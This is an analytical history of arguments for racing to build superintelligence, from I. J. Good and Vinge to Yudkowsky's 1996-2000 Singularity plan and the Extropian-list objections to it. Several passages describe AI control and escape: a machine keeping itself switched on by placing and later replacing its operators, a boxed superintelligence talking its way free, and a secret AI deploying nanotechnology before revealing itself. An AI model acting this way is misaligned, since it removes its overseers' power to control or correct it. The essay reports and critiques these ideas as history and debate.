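# The Case For and Against Building Superintelligence as Fast as Possible by Any Method

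## What is in dispute, and its first statements, 1965 to 1993

Superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists have argued that humanity should build such a mind as soon as it can. A few have gone further, arguing that anyone able to build it should do so by whatever method works first, without waiting for others to agree. Critics answer that rushing, acting alone and not caring which method is used would make the project dangerous.

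Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. That is a lower standard than superintelligence, but many writers expect AGI to lead there quickly through an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve machines improves itself, each new version is better at making improvements, and the process speeds up. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describe it as a chain of events leading fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole.

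Building a separate machine mind is only one possible way to reach superintelligence. Another is uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. A third is intelligence amplification, which means making humans smarter through biology, drugs or links between brains and computers.

Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its makers or humanity want. Its makers and humanity may want different things, which is part of the dispute. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. People discuss superintelligence both as a possible cause of existential risk and as a possible protection against it.

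### Three separate claims

The case for building superintelligence fast, alone and by any means contains three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that sooner is better. The second is that a single company, state or group may go ahead without the consent of the others whom the result would affect. The third is that it hardly matters how the mind comes about or how well its makers understand it. An argument for one claim may not support the others. For instance, if people die because of delay, that is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't settle who has the right to decide.

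The British statistician I. J. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, but he did not support building it by any method. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to merge. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), reprints a 1959 remark of Good's that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

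A government that trusts no foreign power might claim the right to build superintelligence in secret and still spend fifty years on a single design that its engineers fully understand. It would be making the claim about permission, but with no wish for speed and a strict view of method.

A person can also be indifferent to method without being in a hurry. Someone who believes that every sufficiently great mind discovers what is right has no reason to prefer an uploaded brain to an artificial one, but may be content to wait a century while the whole world votes on the matter.

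### Good's paper of 1965

According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Good was the main statistician under Alan Turing and other section heads at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. In the late 1950s he evaluated the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, for IBM. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat traces the 1965 paper to that work, which persuaded Good that neural networks were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine.

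*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." "Ultraintelligent" was Good's word for superintelligent. Most of the paper is about how brains and machines might represent meaning, but later writers have mainly used one short argument from it, which runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
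2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so an "intelligence explosion" follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

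The definition almost guarantees that the machine will be a better designer than any person, but an explosion also requires that each round of improvement not be too much harder than the last. Good's premises are compatible with this requirement being met or not. Suppose the first redesign takes two years. If every later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits into four years, until physical limits intervene. If the easy gains run out and every redesign takes twice as long as the one before, ten redesigns take 2,046 years.

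Another, smaller gap is that Good compared the machine with one person at a time, but designing a computer takes many people, so a machine that outdid every individual engineer might still be worse at it than the industry as a whole. Muehlhauser and Salamon avoid this problem by using a stricter definition, which compares the machine with all of humanity.

In his earlier paper, Good addressed another objection, that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better one because the better one would replace it. He suggested that its makers could instead let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. He also thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he saw the main hope of an explosion in science and the arts in breeding men and women of greater genius.

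Good also had an economic argument. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to produce human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be a bad bargain, but thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. To suggest what that might be worth, he cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. The factor of two was a guess, as was his 1962 suggestion that adding a small percentage to the cost of a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would produce "the baby Newton and better". Both guesses rest on the idea that the human level is not a natural stopping place, so a builder who reaches it has a strong incentive to continue.

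Good offered much less support for the claim about survival. Barrat thinks he meant the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, problems so complex that only better thinking could solve them. Barrat infers this from Good's life and times, but it fits a passage in the paper about machines solving the problems created by "microbes and men". The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a fuller version of the argument in 1988, which lukeprog quotes. Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threaten human existence, but thought people had very little choice about rushing toward them, because a deadly virus, an asteroid or the expansion of the sun would eventually destroy a culture that wasn't capable enough to cope.

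How much hurry this justifies depends on how often such dangers occur. A catastrophe with a probability of one per cent a year has a 26 per cent chance of happening within thirty years, while one that comes on average once in a million years has a chance of about 0.003 per cent. Nuclear war in the 1960s could plausibly be among the more frequent dangers, and so might a virus. Asteroids and the death of the sun are reasons to build superintelligence eventually, but not to hurry.

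### The docile machine, and Good's change of mind

Good's proviso about docility is circular. People are to learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they can rely on its answer only if they already control it well enough to get an honest one. Good kept returning to this difficulty, in passages that lukeprog reprints. In 1970 he warned that switching off the power might not work, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He also proposed an association to study the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

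By 1982 I. J. Good was considering reversing the order of work by building the ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve the philosophical problems. He wrote that this approach "cannot be ruled out", since philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. This is a very pure form of the argument for building first, and it makes the circularity worse, because the makers would be relying on the machine to tell them what its goals should be.

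Late in life Good came to doubt the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. When he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a biographical note in the third person, in which he suspected that the word "survival" in that sentence should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, but his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later gave a copy to Barrat. Barrat is the only source for the note, but there is little reason to doubt it, because he quotes it directly, the award is a matter of record, and the passage repeats a line about man building the "deus ex machina in his own image" from the opening of the 1965 paper.

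### Someone else will build it

In 1966, a year after Good's paper, the writer C. Maxwell Cade described the competition that Good later came to fear. Cade, whom lukeprog quotes, argued that building a superhuman machine would take a major national effort, and that a nation that made the effort would want the machine's help with policy decisions. Withholding information from the machine would spoil its advice, but giving it everything would amount to handing over the government. Cade thought somebody was certain to try anyway, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship, because a nation guided by such a machine would quickly dominate the world. The major nations would have to surrender control to "mechanical ministers" or submit to others that had already done so.

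Cade presented this as a dilemma. He was predicting what nations would do, and predicting this does not mean that any nation has a moral right to go first. The outcome he predicted would also be bad for people in every country, since the winning nation would have given up its own government to win.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, gave the argument its best-known early form. Vinge expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point past which existing models of human affairs would no longer apply, and he saw four ways of getting there:

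- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- Links between humans and computers might grow so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

All the routes except the biological one depended largely on better computer hardware, and he based his forecast mainly on the steady progress of hardware. He allowed that the Singularity might never come. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but some suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

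However, Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This forecast assumes that each step toward superintelligence benefits whoever takes it and that no agreement could bind every party capable of building it. Vinge asserted both points with little evidence, and the prohibition he mentioned came from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*. The forecast gives a reason to race only when combined with the premise that the world will be better off if we build superintelligence before our rivals do.

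Vinge's own view of control makes that premise hard to defend. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines, physically or by rules, and using their results safely. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which masters who think a million times more slowly than you do have locked you in your house. One of their days would give you some 2,700 years to devise helpful advice that would also set you free. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. The same rivalry that defeats a ban therefore also pushes builders toward less careful methods. If Vinge was right, the winner of a race would not control the machine it had built. The winner might still influence how the Singularity begins. Vinge left room for this when he compared the Singularity to an avalanche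 that small things can set off, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

Hoping for such a nudge, he turned to intelligence amplification. He thought it was very likely easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain, and improving on the brain ought to be simpler than working out what a mind is and then constructing one. His proposals ranged from modest ones, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to giving the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

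Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be safer, because humans would take part in the change. By the end of the paper he was no longer sure, and he found some of the proposals frightening. An early reader had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Humans have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person. Vinge still recommended pursuing amplification alongside AI, but he made no promise about its safety.

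Four reasons for haste recur in the debate that followed:

- People are dying now of diseases and old age that a superintelligence might cure, so delay costs lives.
- A superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or a deadly pandemic, that could strike while humanity waits.
- Rivals will build it anyway, a point that companies and states have since made about one another.
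- A greater mind will also be a morally better one, so people have little to fear from what it decides to do.

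## The first plan to reach superintelligence by the quickest route, 1996 to 2000

Between 1996 and 2000 a young American programmer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned three of these reasons into a plan with a deadline, a budget and an organisation. He argued that people were dying every day whom a superintelligence could save, that a new kind of weapon would soon kill nearly everyone, and that a superintelligence would discover what is right. He saw himself as racing against nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, and he was little concerned with rival AI builders.

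Yudkowsky worked out the plan on his own website and on the mailing list of the Extropians, who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. The central idea, the Singularity, came from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading a sentence of Vinge's about it in a library book and knowing at once how he would spend the rest of his life.

Yudkowsky announced his web page *Staring Into the Singularity* to the list in November 1996. He wrote that it would show how incomprehensible smarter minds would be to humans, and why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. He also offered readers an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

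### A date for the Singularity

Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996) argued for the date in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, a letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. The argument, with the missing arithmetic filled in, is as follows.

1. Computers double in power every eighteen months.
2. Once computers do the research, the eighteen months pass in the computers' own time, so each doubling halves the wait for the next one.
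3. Waits of eighteen months, nine months, four and a half months and so on add up to three years. Computing power therefore becomes infinite three years after computers match human researchers.
4. The human brain performs about 10^17 operations a second, and the computers of 1996 managed about 10^12.
5. Closing that gap takes between sixteen and seventeen doublings, or about 25 years. Adding three years gives a Singularity in about 2025.

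This is the favourable case of Good's intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky gave no reason in the letter to expect it. Faster thinking would not by itself speed up the construction of a chip factory or the completion of an experiment. The date also depends on a rough guess about the brain, and each factor of ten in that guess moves the date by five years. Yudkowsky himself called these arguments "actually totally implausible" in the letter. He wrote that they were too optimistic because a dish of bacteria never does outgrow the world in four days, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think.

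Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) gave a more careful account in *Singularity Analysis*, a reply to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that a human-level AI would quickly become superhuman. He described a loop in which a more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. The AI keeps improving if each gain leads to another at least as large, but gets stuck if each gain leads to a smaller one.

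Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would get stuck below the human level until it understood its own architecture, and would then quickly surpass humans without stopping at their level. He repeatedly conceded that More could be right, but thought that even then an AI would stay at the human level for at most ten years. His guess mattered for the plan because a sudden jump would leave people no time to live alongside a human-level AI, study it and decide whether to continue.

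### Why he was in a hurry

Yudkowsky's longest-held reason for building superintelligence quickly was the number of people who die. In a January mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that one of the main moral drivers behind the Singularity was to stop the loss of 150,000 lives a day, and that he had believed this since he first heard the word "Singularity". The argument assumes that a superintelligence would end death almost at once. If so, each year of delay would mean about 55 million more deaths.

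About six billion people were alive in 2000, so adding one percentage point to the risk of human extinction would kill 60 million people on average, slightly more than died in an ordinary year. Someone who counted only the lives of people then alive, and counted them equally, should therefore accept a year's delay if it lowered the risk by one percentage point.

Yudkowsky based his deadline on nanotechnology, not on such a comparison. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a web document he revised in 2000, mentions the 150,000 deaths at the end of its timeline, as something the finished AI would stop.

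Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to war. In January 1999, when he was nineteen, he explained in the thread *Major Technologies* why he thought the deterrence that had restrained the nuclear powers would fail. Nanotechnological weapons would be far more destructive than nuclear ones and better suited to a surprise attack. Their users would have more to gain, and a country could develop them with less warning to others. A nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to building them might strike first. He also warned of "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume the whole planet. He thought defences might stop machines that had malfunctioned, but not machines designed as weapons.

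If anyone could build such weapons, these would be serious reasons to doubt deterrence, but they are not evidence of how soon anyone could. Yudkowsky admitted in the plan that he could not find an account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, and that he had trouble picturing the descent into chaos in detail.

By March 1999 Yudkowsky was giving humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of survival. A list member, den Otter (1999), quoted the estimate in the thread *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. In the quoted passage, Yudkowsky thought the most realistic date for success with a seed AI was 2020, whereas a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. A seed AI is an early AI, at first less able than a human, that rewrites itself until it surpasses humans. At best, his own design might succeed in 2006, but the war might come as early as 2003. The war would therefore come before AI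 on both the likeliest and the earliest dates.

Den Otter preferred to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky (1999) replied the same day that a "Power", his word for a superintelligence, might be kind, whereas there was no chance that grey goo would spare anyone. He concluded that creating an AI Power as fast as possible gave a person the best chance of getting whatever they wanted, "almost regardless" of how likely the Power was to be hostile.

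### A mind that would know what is right

Yudkowsky had a further reason to trust a Power. In a December 1998 discussion on the list with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he held that if an action really is the moral one, superintelligences will follow the reasoning that shows this (Yudkowsky, 1998). Bostrom was not at all certain of this, since some very intelligent people are wicked.

In the thread *Subjective Morality* the following month, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that nobody knew what morality requires, and that if he had known he would not have been building superintelligences "to clue me in". In another message to the thread, he suggested defining objective morality as "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. The first remark treats morality as a fact that a superintelligence could discover, in which case it might get morality wrong, or get it right and not care.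 The second makes whatever a superintelligence chooses moral by definition, so calling its choices moral tells people nothing about how it will treat them.

In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He was willing to accept human extinction, and thought it might not be so horrible if humanity died giving birth to something greater.

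That left the possibility that nothing matters at all. His answer was an argument from moral indifference:

1. Either some outcomes are better than others, or none are.
2. If none are, no choice can be a mistake, and building a superintelligence loses nothing.
3. Only the case in which some outcomes are better can therefore affect the decision.
4. In that case humans do not know which outcomes are better, but a superintelligence could find out and act on the answer.
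5. People should therefore build one.

In the same thread, Yudkowsky (1999) defended the starting point by saying that anyone who wants to choose intelligently has to assume that some consequences are preferable to others. In *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote that the case in which all goals have zero value "cancels out" when deciding where to put one's effort. He is arithmetically right on this narrow point. If there is a 90 per cent chance that nothing has value, building and not building both score zero in that case, so the choice depends only on the remaining 10 per cent.

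However, cancelling a possibility does not favour either side, so the argument supports building only if the fourth step is true. The first step also overlooks that people's lives matter to them and to those who love them, even if no value exists independently of what anyone cares about. In that case, a superintelligence that searched for objective value would find none, and destroying the world in the search would still be a loss.

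He trusted mature Powers, but not every mind on the way to becoming one. In a third message to the March thread, Yudkowsky (1999) said he worried about an early transhuman "running amuck", whether it had begun as a person or an AI. He thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the same truth, whatever ideas it had started with. If that is right, it matters little who builds the first superintelligence or what they believe, as long as it gets through the early stage.

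### How he found the deadline

The plan contains a simple method for setting priorities, based on what Yudkowsky called "Current Rate No Singularity" dates. Each is his estimate of when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and none of the other technologies on the list came first. For the uploading date, for example, he assumed that nobody would have nanotechnology to help with it.

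| Technology | Yudkowsky's date at the current rate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adult brain modification for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Direct links between brains and computers | 2020 |
| First contributions from people with brain modifications made in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Widespread uploading | 2060 |

Yudkowsky started from Eric Drexler's prediction, quoted in *Wired* in 1995, that nanotechnology would arrive in 2015. He moved the date earlier in response to reported breakthroughs and new investment. Because he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, he thought any technology that could save it had to arrive by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

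He then looked for a technology that could arrive in time. Finishing AI by 2010 would mean fitting twenty years of progress into the ten years from 2000, twice the normal pace, and finishing it by 2005 would mean four times the normal pace. Uploading would need to go four times as fast as normal just to be ready by 2010. He also thought AI was easier to speed up because it was easy to invest in.

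In an April message, Yudkowsky (1999) rejected intelligence amplification (IA), which Vinge had recommended, because "IA just takes too damn long". He thought any major enhancement would have to start in infancy.

Yudkowsky therefore chose the technology by speed. In the plan, he wrote that people could not risk being "picky" about what kind of Singularity they got. He doubted it would ultimately matter whether a mature mind had begun as a human baby or an AI. He argued that even people who disagreed and preferred uploading had no good reason to sabotage AI research, because fighting among supporters of the Singularity would make every version of it less likely and nanotechnological war more likely.

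The method usefully compares technologies instead of considering one alone, but its result depends on the gap between two very uncertain dates. Yudkowsky's earlier estimate gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012 and a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. If the remaining probability splits evenly between earlier and later dates, an AI finished at the end of 2006 would have a more than 80 per cent chance of arriving before nanotechnology. Once he had moved the even-chance date to 2010 or earlier, an AI finished in 2010 had at best an even chance of arriving first. This is why he wanted AI by 2005, although he conceded that his own schedule made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

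### The quiet ending

The plan was to begin with a software business. A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would give away a new programming language and AI tools that made software cheaper to write. Companies would build an industry on them, and the industry's improvements would go into a seed AI. Yudkowsky guessed that $100,000 would get the work started. He thought that with $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute should definitely reach the Singularity, and might even do it before the deadline.

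In the last stage of the plan, if the Institute's own machines were not powerful enough, it would quietly rent the best computer it could find, perhaps for a few days and a couple of million dollars. Once the AI had surpassed humans, it would use a small laboratory in the basement to produce nanotechnology, probably within days. Tiny machines would then copy themselves across the world, which Yudkowsky intended as protection against any self-copying machines released later. The AI would reveal itself only when there were enough machines to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots.

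In October 1999, before he finished the plan, Yudkowsky sent the list a timetable headed *The next 100 months*. The AI would start on 8 January 2008, running on the world's spare computing power. It would begin rewriting itself at 9 a.m. New York time, and the Singularity would happen at 2 p.m. The public would have heard only that the Institute was testing an AI. "No time to panic", he wrote. He later dropped the idea of using computers all over the world, mainly because it gave regulators and protesters an obvious target.

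The plan did not include seeking public consent. Yudkowsky expected many people to object, and hoped to finish before the Singularity became a political issue. He wanted his supporters to oppose regulation of AI research, and to be ready to evade it or move the project abroad if it came. He did set limits on persuasion. Writers could leave the most shocking ideas out of an introduction, but they must not lie, and a reader who later learned the whole story should not feel deceived.

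He also argued against deciding the AI's design by vote. He wrote that these were engineering questions, and that neither a board of directors nor "a planetary plebiscite" was likely to improve the answers. He dreaded a board that would lose its nerve just before the AI was due to run, or demand crude safety rules that could not work. He would leave the decision to whoever understood the AI best, because he thought such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal".

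This argument has some merit, since a committee can easily make a complicated system worse and an expert can see problems that voters cannot. But whether to put everyone's life at risk depends on what people are willing to accept, and an expert cannot learn that from knowing how to program an AI. The appeal to self-preservation is also weak coming from Yudkowsky, who had written that he was prepared for the project to end in the death of everyone he loved, and so was willing to take a gamble that many others would have considered suicidal.

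### If nanotechnology came first

Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race. His favourite fallback was to design a cruder seed AI in advance and run it on the powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through far more possibilities, as Deep Blue had done when it beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The dangerous period would then last only from the arrival of nanotechnology to the first nanocomputers, or slightly longer. He was not sure that brute force could reach the human level, but thought it "worth a shot". In the main plan, he was indifferent to whether superintelligence came through AI or another route. The fallback would have extended that indifference to the design of the AI, because a brute-force AI would depend less on good design.

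If that failed, he proposed emergency brain enhancement, in which people would attach tiny devices to individual neurons and try every way of increasing the brain's power. The aim was to make someone smart enough to write the seed AI or find another solution. Weapons would probably come before devices delicate enough to work inside a living brain, so anyone attempting this would have to prepare designs years ahead, rely on the goodwill of whoever controlled the technology, or take fewer safety precautions.

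The plan included space stations to guarantee that somebody survived. They would have to sustain life indefinitely, support a growing population, and be out of range before armies had nanotechnology. In this part of the plan, Yudkowsky put the survival of the species ahead of that of individuals, including himself. He wrote that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, someone would eventually write an AI.

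Yudkowsky even planned for a nuclear war, which he thought would set civilisation back by ten to fifty years without wiping out humanity. He suggested storing knowledge of AI where it could survive, perhaps in Australia. Such a war might also have delayed the nanotechnology he feared, but in the January 1999 exchange he guessed that nanotechnology would recover quickly and that humanity's chances might be no better the second time. He then asked everyone on the list "not to deliberately start a nuclear war".

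### The arithmetic of haste

An appendix to the plan explains how to choose between actions. You list the possible futures and decide how good or bad each one is. For each action, you multiply the value of every future by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky gave an example with two actions:

| | Nanotechnological war | Singularity | Anything else |
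|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Action 2 | 20% | 45% | 35% |

He did not assign values to the outcomes, so the example has no answer as it stands. Suppose that a Singularity is worth 1, that a war costs L, and that anything else counts as zero. The totals are then:

- Action 1: 0.50 − 0.30L
- Action 2: 0.45 − 0.20L

Although Action 2 makes a Singularity less likely, it is the better choice when L is greater than 0.5, meaning that losing the world matters more than half as much as reaching the Singularity. For example, if a war would be as bad as a Singularity would be good, the totals are 0.20 for Action 1 and 0.25 for Action 2.

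Counting "anything else" as zero is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's belief that a surviving humanity would eventually reach the Singularity. On that view, most of these other futures contain a delayed Singularity. If these futures are worth even 0.34 on average, Action 2 is the better choice whatever value the war is given. In this example, his assumptions favour avoiding a catastrophe over reaching the Singularity quickly. His case for speed also required the claim that only an early AI could prevent the catastrophe.

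The example also leaves out the danger from the AI itself, since it counts every Singularity as a success. Yet in March 1999 Yudkowsky had called the way the Powers would treat humans "a fifty-fifty coinflip", in a message that Brown (1999) quoted in the same thread. Suppose that half of all Singularities are good and the other half are as bad as a war. The totals become:

- Action 1: 0.25 − 0.55L
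- Action 2: 0.225 − 0.425L

Now Action 2 is the better choice whenever L is greater than 0.2. Adding the risk from AI makes the action with the higher chance of a Singularity harder to justify.

In a simpler model, the future turns out either well or terribly, and hurrying is certain to produce an AI before the outside danger strikes. Hurrying is then the better choice if the hurried AI is more likely to turn out well than waiting is.

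If waiting leaves a 30 per cent chance of survival and a good outcome, hurrying is better as long as the hurried AI's risk of disaster is below 70 per cent, so even a 50 per cent risk would be worth taking. If the danger from other causes while waiting is only 5 per cent, and an AI built later would be safe, hurrying is better only when the hurried AI's risk is below 5 per cent, and a 50 per cent risk would be far too high.

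Yudkowsky's 30 per cent was his estimate of humanity's chances overall. It included the chance that AI would arrive in time and turn out well, which he considered ten times as likely as all the other happy outcomes put together. Taken literally, his figures leave only about 3 per cent for those other outcomes, so hurrying would be worthwhile even if the AI had a 97 per cent chance of ending in disaster. He could therefore recommend speed almost regardless of whether the AI would be hostile, but his argument depended heavily on his estimate of the danger humanity faced without AI. Brown thought humanity had a very good chance of surviving the new technologies without an early AI.

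In practice, an AI built later would carry some risk too. Suppose that waiting exposes the world to a 5 per cent risk from other sources but reduces the risk from AI to 10 per cent. The chance of a good outcome with waiting is then 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent, so hurrying is better only if the hurried AI's risk is below 14.5 per cent. The case for delay therefore depends on whether the extra time would reduce the danger from AI by more than the danger it adds from elsewhere.

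The plan contains no estimate of that reduction, and at the time Yudkowsky saw little reason to make one. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had believed that if humanity survived nanotechnology, the Singularity would follow and would be too smart to be corrupted. Much later, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he wrote that he had spent several years as an accelerationist before recognising that alignment "didn't come free".

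### What became of the dates

The Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, and most of the plan was soon out of date. Yudkowsky added a note to it explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private research team to build one with far fewer resources. The Institute might not need to create an industry, and it no longer intended to publish its code as it went along. It kept the older strategy as a fallback. Dropping open development weakened a safeguard, because Yudkowsky had counted on the engineers being able to take the public code elsewhere if the Institute's board interfered.

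The new approach made Yudkowsky more optimistic about timing. In January 2001 he wrote that his expected date for the Singularity had moved from 2025 to 2008. By then he had also decided that making a superintelligence friendly might take extra effort, which he had previously denied.

The years 2005, 2008 and 2010 passed without a Singularity, and 2015 passed without a nanotechnological war. Survival is weak evidence that Yudkowsky overestimated the danger, since nobody would have been left to record the other result. The absence of the weapons is much stronger evidence. He had earlier given nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. If the remaining 5 per cent is split evenly between earlier and later dates, that leaves about one chance in forty that it would arrive after 2020. In 2026 nobody can build the self-copying machines he feared. He had allowed that both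 technologies might develop more slowly, but thought it unsafe to plan on having until 2020.

Yudkowsky's predicted dates for AI without special effort were much more accurate. General-purpose AI systems appeared within a few years of 2020, although superintelligence had not arrived by the end of 2026. AI therefore came before nanotechnology, an order he had thought possible only with an extraordinary effort to speed up AI.

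## Objections raised at the time and the replies, 1998 to 2001

Yudkowsky argued for his plan in public while he was still working it out, and other members of the Extropian list objected to nearly every part of it. They also disagreed with one another. Some doubted that anyone could win a race to superintelligence, while others feared the winner more than they feared the weapons Yudkowsky wanted to outrun.

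### Would growth be sudden?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate about Vinge's prediction. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropian list.

Vinge expected smarter minds to make progress much faster. Hanson replied that people usually make the easiest improvements first. He noted that schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and that factory workers gain less from each additional year of practice. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, yet chips did not improve any faster because designing them had become harder. Max More expected a "Surge, not a Singularity", because even a very fast mind would have to wait for its experiments to finish and would need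 money and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

Hanson then challenged Yudkowsky's argument that each doubling of computer power would halve the wait for the next. He pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the time computers took to double in power. He also doubted that hiring twice as many hardware researchers would halve that time. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve the exchange in a selection of posts.

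Yudkowsky, who had already called the calculation implausible, answered that he meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. He thought that with the computing power of a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a superhuman AI within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He said he believed in the Singularity "Because I, personally, think I can do it."

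Positive feedback does not have to produce an explosion. Money in a savings account earns interest on its interest but grows at a steady rate. Damien Sullivan, another participant, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for that loop to become explosive. Yudkowsky's confidence in his own skill did not answer this objection.

That December another list member, Billy Brown, put the question into a formula. Brown suggested that the rate of progress is roughly

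(R × P × I) / (T × C)

R stands for the resources each researcher has, P for the number of researchers, and I for their average intelligence. T is how advanced technology already is, and C is the time and effort researchers spend communicating. Doubling intelligence doubles the rate of progress, but the rate falls back to its old level once technology is twice as advanced, unless something else also improves. Brown expected progress to accelerate, because technology also gives researchers more resources and makes communication easier, but he thought an AI that kept improving one narrow ability would eventually get stuck because its other abilities had not kept up.

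How much it matters to be first depends largely on how fast an AI improves. A project with a six-month lead is about 19 per cent ahead if an AI's abilities double every two years, but 67 million times ahead if they double every week, in which case it can probably do whatever it wants. If Hanson was right, a careful builder would gain little by rushing to beat a careless one, and the first superintelligence could not disarm the world within days, as Yudkowsky's plan required. The argument about daily deaths is less affected, since even a slowly improving AI might cure diseases.

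### Brown's case for many equal actors

Brown also asked Yudkowsky why anyone should build a seed AI. On 7 December 1998 Yudkowsky replied, "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He would not try to slow nanotechnology down, because he thought that would only take it from Zyvex, an American company working on it, and give it to Saddam Hussein.

Brown (1998) had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised machine for assembling molecules would have more parts than a space shuttle, so engineers would advance in small steps and no group would get far ahead. A week later Brown (1998) added that nanotechnology would make manufacturing more like writing software, but somebody would still have to produce the designs, and designing a device able to outcompete every living thing would be daunting. He thought military researchers were more likely to build limited versions,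 and defences against them.

Yudkowsky continued to argue that deterrence would fail against such weapons. He wrote in August 1999 that with mature nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could have a complete arsenal within hours. That would be a good reason to fear the finished technology, but it doesn't answer Brown's point about how long the design would take, since even a criminal who planned to steal a design would have to wait for someone to make it.

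Brown did not trust any single being with unlimited power. He thought people were more likely to come through the Singularity safely if many individuals of roughly equal power could restrain one another. This works if the others can stop an attacker, but otherwise each additional actor makes the world more dangerous. If each actor has a 1 per cent chance per year of launching an unstoppable attack, the yearly risk is about 5 per cent with five actors and about 63 per cent with a hundred. Brown expected defences to keep up with weapons and Yudkowsky did not, so each man's view of whether equality would be safe was consistent with his expectations.

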